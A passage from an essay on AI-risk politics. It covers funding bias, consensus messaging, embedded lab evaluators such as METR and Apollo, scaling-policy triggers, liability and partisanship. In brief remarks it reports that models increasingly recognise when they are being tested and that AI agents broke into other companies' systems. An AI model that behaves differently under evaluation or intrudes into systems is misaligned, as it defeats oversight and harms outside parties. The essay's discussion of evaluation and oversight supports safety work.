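Neither study shows that money changed anyone's conclusions. The evidence is stronger in medicine, where researchers can compare company-funded and independent trials of similar treatments. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that company-funded studies were about 27 percent more likely to report that a drug or device worked. Research on AI catastrophe allows no such comparison, because researchers can't test predictions of catastrophe in repeated trials.

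It is also unclear which conclusion a sponsor of AI research would want. A drug company wants its drug to look safe and effective, while a frontier lab may want its models to look powerful to investors and harmless to regulators. The critics of shared funding point out that philanthropists who worry about AI pay for much of the research on catastrophic risk. Money could therefore bias worried experts as well as sceptical ones.

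Field and colleagues' interviews come closest to measuring the effect of institutional interests. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some participants thought the labs exaggerate because they answer to investors. Others faulted universities for a culture in which criticism earns respect. One PhD student feared that colleagues would think him "a bit of a crackpot" for mentioning an intelligence explosion. Lab researchers also cited their experience of watching several confident predictions about AI's limits fail.

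Incentives or knowledge could produce this divide, and so could selection, because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab. Former lab employees might help to separate these explanations, since they have inside experience but no longer depend on the salary. The four in the study had mixed views, but four people are too few to settle the question. The researchers interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited and did not choose them at random.

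In the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel, forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists. This gives some reason to doubt that employment matters much. However, the industry group covers many companies besides the frontier labs, so averaging could have hidden a distinctive view among lab employees.

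### How politics weakens a consensus

When experts do agree, telling the public may change opinion. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed a "gateway belief model" of how this happens. People who learn that scientists agree first raise their estimate of how many do. They then become more certain that climate change is real and caused by humans, and worry about it more, which makes them more willing to support action. When the researchers told participants that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate, their average estimate of that figure rose by about 13 points. Their other opinions changed much less.

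Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, objected in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017) that the experiment did not support the claim in its title. People who read the message were not meaningfully more supportive of climate action than people who had not. The later steps of the model relied on a correlation between people changing one answer and changing the others. Van der Linden and two colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found small effects on the later steps.

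The largest international test partly supports each side. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) gave 10,527 people in 27 countries messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. The messages corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but did not increase their support for public action.

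Politicisation can remove even the modest effects of scientific information. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), Toby Bolsen and James Druckman asked Americans about hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas and about carbon nanotubes, tiny carbon cylinders with uses in energy. Favourable scientific information made people more supportive. Some participants also read that politics colours scientific work and makes it hard to know what evidence to believe. According to Pate and colleagues' summary of the results, this politicised information could push support below that of a control group.

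Bolsen and Druckman then tested two ways to protect the scientific message. A warning that people might dismiss the evidence for political reasons restored support when it came before the politicised claim. A correction afterwards could also help, especially when the researchers had asked people to weigh the information evenly. The warning probably works because people already know the accusation is a common tactic when they hear it, whereas a correction has to undo doubt that has already formed.

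The charge that Bolsen and Druckman tested is much like the charge that AI warnings are a hoax or a bid for regulatory capture. But they gave people scientific information that a technology was useful, while AI experts would more often say that one is dangerous, and people may react differently to that. A warning about such a charge can also restore confidence only in a consensus that exists, and a campaign could not honestly tell the public that 97 percent of AI experts expect a catastrophe.

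AI experts are more divided than climate scientists were while the American public was splitting by party over climate change. Climate scientists had largely agreed that humans were causing warming, so opponents of climate policy who wanted to make the science look unsettled had to promote a small number of dissenters. Opponents of AI rules can quote LeCun, who is as distinguished as Hinton or Bengio. The public is less divided over AI than the experts in at least one way, since majorities of both parties want AI companies to go more slowly or the government to do more.

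An honest message about expert agreement on AI would have to be narrower than the one about climate. Experts could say that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, or that agents have broken into outside companies' systems, without claiming to agree about extinction. They could add that even many sceptics take a small risk seriously. A warning like the one Bolsen and Druckman tested might protect these statements from the charge that they are political, though nobody seems to have tried it with AI.

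Politicisation could also prevent experts from reaching agreement in the first place. An expert whose side has become a political camp risks more by changing her mind, since colleagues may see it as disloyal and opponents may treat it as an admission that her side was wrong. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were willing to raise their estimates if METR, or a similar group, found dangerous abilities by 2030. Such a finding would narrow the disagreement only if the sceptics still regarded the evaluator as neutral at that point.

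## What would let people who doubt the labs trust a safety decision?

A better explanation from a frontier lab will not persuade someone who thinks the lab acts only for profit. The test for each proposal is therefore whether it would expose or prevent a dangerous decision even if that person is right about the lab's motives.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers have usually had black-box access, which means they can send prompts to a finished model and study its answers, but cannot see how the company trained it or how it uses unreleased models. In September 2026 Amodei promised embedded evaluators, whose role would be closer to that of the supervisors who work inside large banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training methods as well as finished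 models.

Anthropic started by giving employee-level access to six staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms and reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November.

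| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
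| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions and records of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Mowshowitz's account gives no separate terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

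The fourth organisation is Transluce. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose well, but that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can prove the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which would matter a great deal if OpenAI had something to hide. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would look bad for OpenAI, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

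Anthropic's arrangement leaves a similar gap. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the results of a separate investigation that began before the embedded team started. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may well be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR did at least publish a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

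The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference was small, and Anthropic had handed over the private version voluntarily. A lab with a worse secret might not, so evaluators need a right to see documents that a lab would rather withhold.

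Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Bank examiners also have legal authority. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

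### Is METR independent?

Townhall quotes Sacks as objecting that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's own list of supporters gives the claim about investors some basis. The list includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021.

In a more widely shared version of the charge, Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify this. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Moskovitz said they were all in his foundation and brought him no personal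 benefit. Even so, a foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when their price rises.

METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it a significant amount of free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, a rule that used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR has plenty of other funding, and its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

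The ties between staff are harder to remove. METR acknowledges, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

METR also depends on the labs for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies affected how the exercise was designed, including the offer of a "silent exit". This dependence is probably a more serious problem than METR's donors, because Anthropic can't cut METR's budget but can end its access, and an evaluator that loses access has much less to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend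 on the company operationally, which is difficult for a team that uses the company's offices and laptops.

People who distrust METR can still learn from it if they give more weight to its criticism than to its reassurance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator serving Anthropic's interests would gladly have made the first statement, but would have had little reason to make the second two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The finding that Claude was speeding up Anthropic's research is weaker evidence of METR's independence, since investors might have welcomed it.

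A better system would not let the lab choose its evaluator. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this approach on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then polluted less. METR already has separate funding, but nobody assigns it to a lab or repeats its work, and Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their evaluators directly. If a public body kept the list of evaluators, Sacks and other critics could nominate some of them.

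### Triggers written in advance

A lab can also announce in advance what would make it stop. Observers can then compare what it promised with what it did, without having to guess its motives. But the lab can change the promise, as Anthropic did in February with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework likewise says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

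Even if nobody rewrites a trigger, it can fail because the lab usually decides whether it has been met. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read Anthropic's policy alongside her colleagues' findings and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and reports METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose a lab had promised to slow down once its pace of progress doubled. That estimate would trigger the promise if it applied whenever the lab could not rule out a doubling, but not if it applied only when the lab was sure of one. A self-interested lab will prefer the second wording, and few readers will notice the difference.

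To bind a lab that people distrust, a promise would have to specify what will be measured, let an outsider measure it, and specify who has to prove what when the result is uncertain. Changes to the promise would take effect only after a notice period and would not apply to models already in training. The lab would also have to lose more by breaking the promise than it gained. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it sets a small penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. Developers can still rewrite the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

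### Reporting, audits and liability

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a dishonest lab would comply mainly because it expected someone to discover any violation. SB 53 makes discovery more likely by protecting employees who report serious dangers, and outside investigators such as Transluce also help.

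According to Erickson, audits burden small companies most, while liability burdens large ones. A $5 million audit costs 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a revenue threshold meant to spare small companies, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that start-ups dispute whether it does. One possible reason is that large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

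Liability does not depend on good motives, because even a company that cares only about money will try to avoid paying damages. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that this incentive fails when a company can't pay for the harm it causes or can expect to escape a lawsuit, and that a regulator may then do better.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and could remove the risk for $2 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the precaution is well worth $2 billion to society. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million and they have no financial reason to pay for the precaution. A company worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May, would face an expected loss of almost $10 billion and would pay. Erickson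 is therefore right that liability weighs more heavily on the largest labs, but this also means it does least to restrain a small company with a dangerous model.

Liability is also difficult because victims must prove that an AI model contributed to the harm. If a criminal empties someone's bank account, the victim may never discover that a model helped, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Audits and incident reports can supply some of the evidence a court needs, so they complement liability more than they replace it.

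### Learning from the airlines

Airlines do not advertise that they crash less often than their rivals. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, traces this habit to the 1930s, when carriers kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements. Pan Am, however, promoted its security in the 1980s during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. After a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, the industry stopped using the word "safe". An Anthropic television advertisement opened on a burning house, and OpenAI's Sam Altman at first took it for satire. Gioino thinks that Amodei talks about safety so much that he makes the public more afraid of all AI, including Anthropic's.

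Her advice might improve the labs' image, but it would give doubters no reason to trust them. Airlines can stay quiet about safety because others watch them. The law requires safety briefings and inspections, and government investigators publish the causes of crashes.

Airlines also share safety information with each other. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and other staff, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for honest errors reported within ten days. In the late 1990s the American industry and government formed a joint team to study accident data. The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 percent over the following decade, although newer aircraft and new rules contributed too.

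The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could play a similar role for AI companies. Its members later agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Like airlines, AI companies suffer from each other's accidents, because most people distrust AI executives without distinguishing much between them. But sharing safety evidence can help competitors advance, unlike sharing a repair to an aircraft door. The evidence Anthropic redacted concerned both how dangerous its progress was and how to achieve it. Sacks could also call an agreement not to compete on safety a cartel.

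Industry bodies that can't punish anyone do badly on the test of bad motives. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies with poor records may have joined for the reputation.

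In June, Amodei called for a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and a government agency could block or withdraw models. This would protect against labs with bad motives better than a voluntary arrangement would, but companies can deceive even the FAA. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA evaluators about the flight-control software involved. AI also lacks agreed tests comparable to aviation's tests of wing strength, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

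### Messengers and messages

Institutions like these take years to build, and someone has to tell the public what they find. In *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections of false claims about climate change worked best when they came from a Republican, including among Republican readers, probably because people didn't expect them from that party. A Republican such as Jay Obernolte may therefore be more convincing about AI risk than a scientist who works for a lab, and he loses nothing if Anthropic's motives turn out to be bad. If a Democrat spoke alongside him, it would be harder for either party to claim the issue.

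In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

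This advice could backfire with people who suspect a hidden agenda. If a group that mainly fears extinction campaigns about children because that polls better, critics will eventually notice and have a fair complaint. A campaign about jobs may also produce laws about jobs, which are more likely to divide the parties and would not make a lab test its models. Citing the break-in at Hugging Face avoids both problems, because it is a concrete event and an example of the danger safety researchers fear. It also impressed Engagious's conservative focus groups after warnings from executives had failed.

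### Can campaigners keep the parties out?

People who work on AI safety have argued in online forums about how far they can prevent a partisan split. Some think this is urgent, because safety rules would be unlikely to last if one party came to oppose all of them. They advise campaigners to present AI risk as a technical problem, brief both parties and give early access to journalists of different political leanings. They would avoid either merging with or attacking the AI ethics movement, which many conservatives associate with the left. Their model is the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, which governments reached without much party conflict.

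Others reply that campaigners have little control over this. They argue that a two-party system will turn AI into a party issue as it becomes more important to voters, whatever anyone says. They would rather delay this and pass bills while the public is paying little attention. The writers Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon called this kind of quiet cooperation between parties "Secret Congress" in 2021.

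The two sides disagree about whether attention alone is enough to divide the parties. The Take It Down Act suggests it isn't, since the president's wife promoted it publicly and almost nobody voted against it. Data centres attracted far more attention in 2026, and in August most supporters of each party still opposed having them nearby. Division seems more likely when leaders take opposite sides, so partisanship is not inevitable. But campaigners could not have stopped Trump from calling the danger a hoax, and courting Republicans more carefully might not have changed his mind.

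Working quietly also fails the test of bad motives. Regulatory capture is easiest when legislators and lobbyists negotiate a law out of public view, so people who already suspect the labs would have good reason to suspect the law.

### The case for politicising AI

Some political theorists would reject the goal of keeping AI out of politics. Chantal Mouffe argues in *On the Political* (2005) that when governments present political choices as matters for experts, voters have no legitimate way to choose an alternative, so conflict returns as moral condemnation or populist revolt. Colin Hay similarly argues in *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) that handing decisions to experts and markets has made people more cynical by teaching them that politics can't change anything.

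Josh Simons applies this kind of argument to AI in *Algorithms for the People* (2023), which treats the design of machine-learning systems as a political choice that citizens should be able to contest. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the public should challenge the companies' power over AI directly. Trippenbach and colleagues want mobilisation for a more practical reason. They say elites and institutions mostly decide issues that few voters care about, and they expected the technology lobby to win under the Trump administration.

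The argument is strong where a decision depends on values. No evaluator can determine how much risk of disaster is acceptable in return for faster medical progress, or whether America should slow down if China might not. The damage and casualty thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill set how much danger other people must accept, even though they may look technical, and a company that expects to profit from the models should not settle them alone. The Pentagon made a similar point about elected government when it objected to Anthropic's limits on military use.

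Mouffe's case for open conflict is much weaker when applied to disputes about what has already happened, such as whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because these are questions of fact rather than values. Central banking shows one way to divide the work between politicians and experts. Britain's elected government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. Congress could likewise debate and set the level of risk it will accept, and leave independent evaluators to measure whether a model exceeds it. Evaluators would still make some political choices, such as which dangers to measure first.

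People who lose a democratic vote also accept defeat partly because they can try again at the next election. Defeat will be harder to accept for people who think a mistake with AI could be permanent, and for people who fear that a new regulator would never give up its power.
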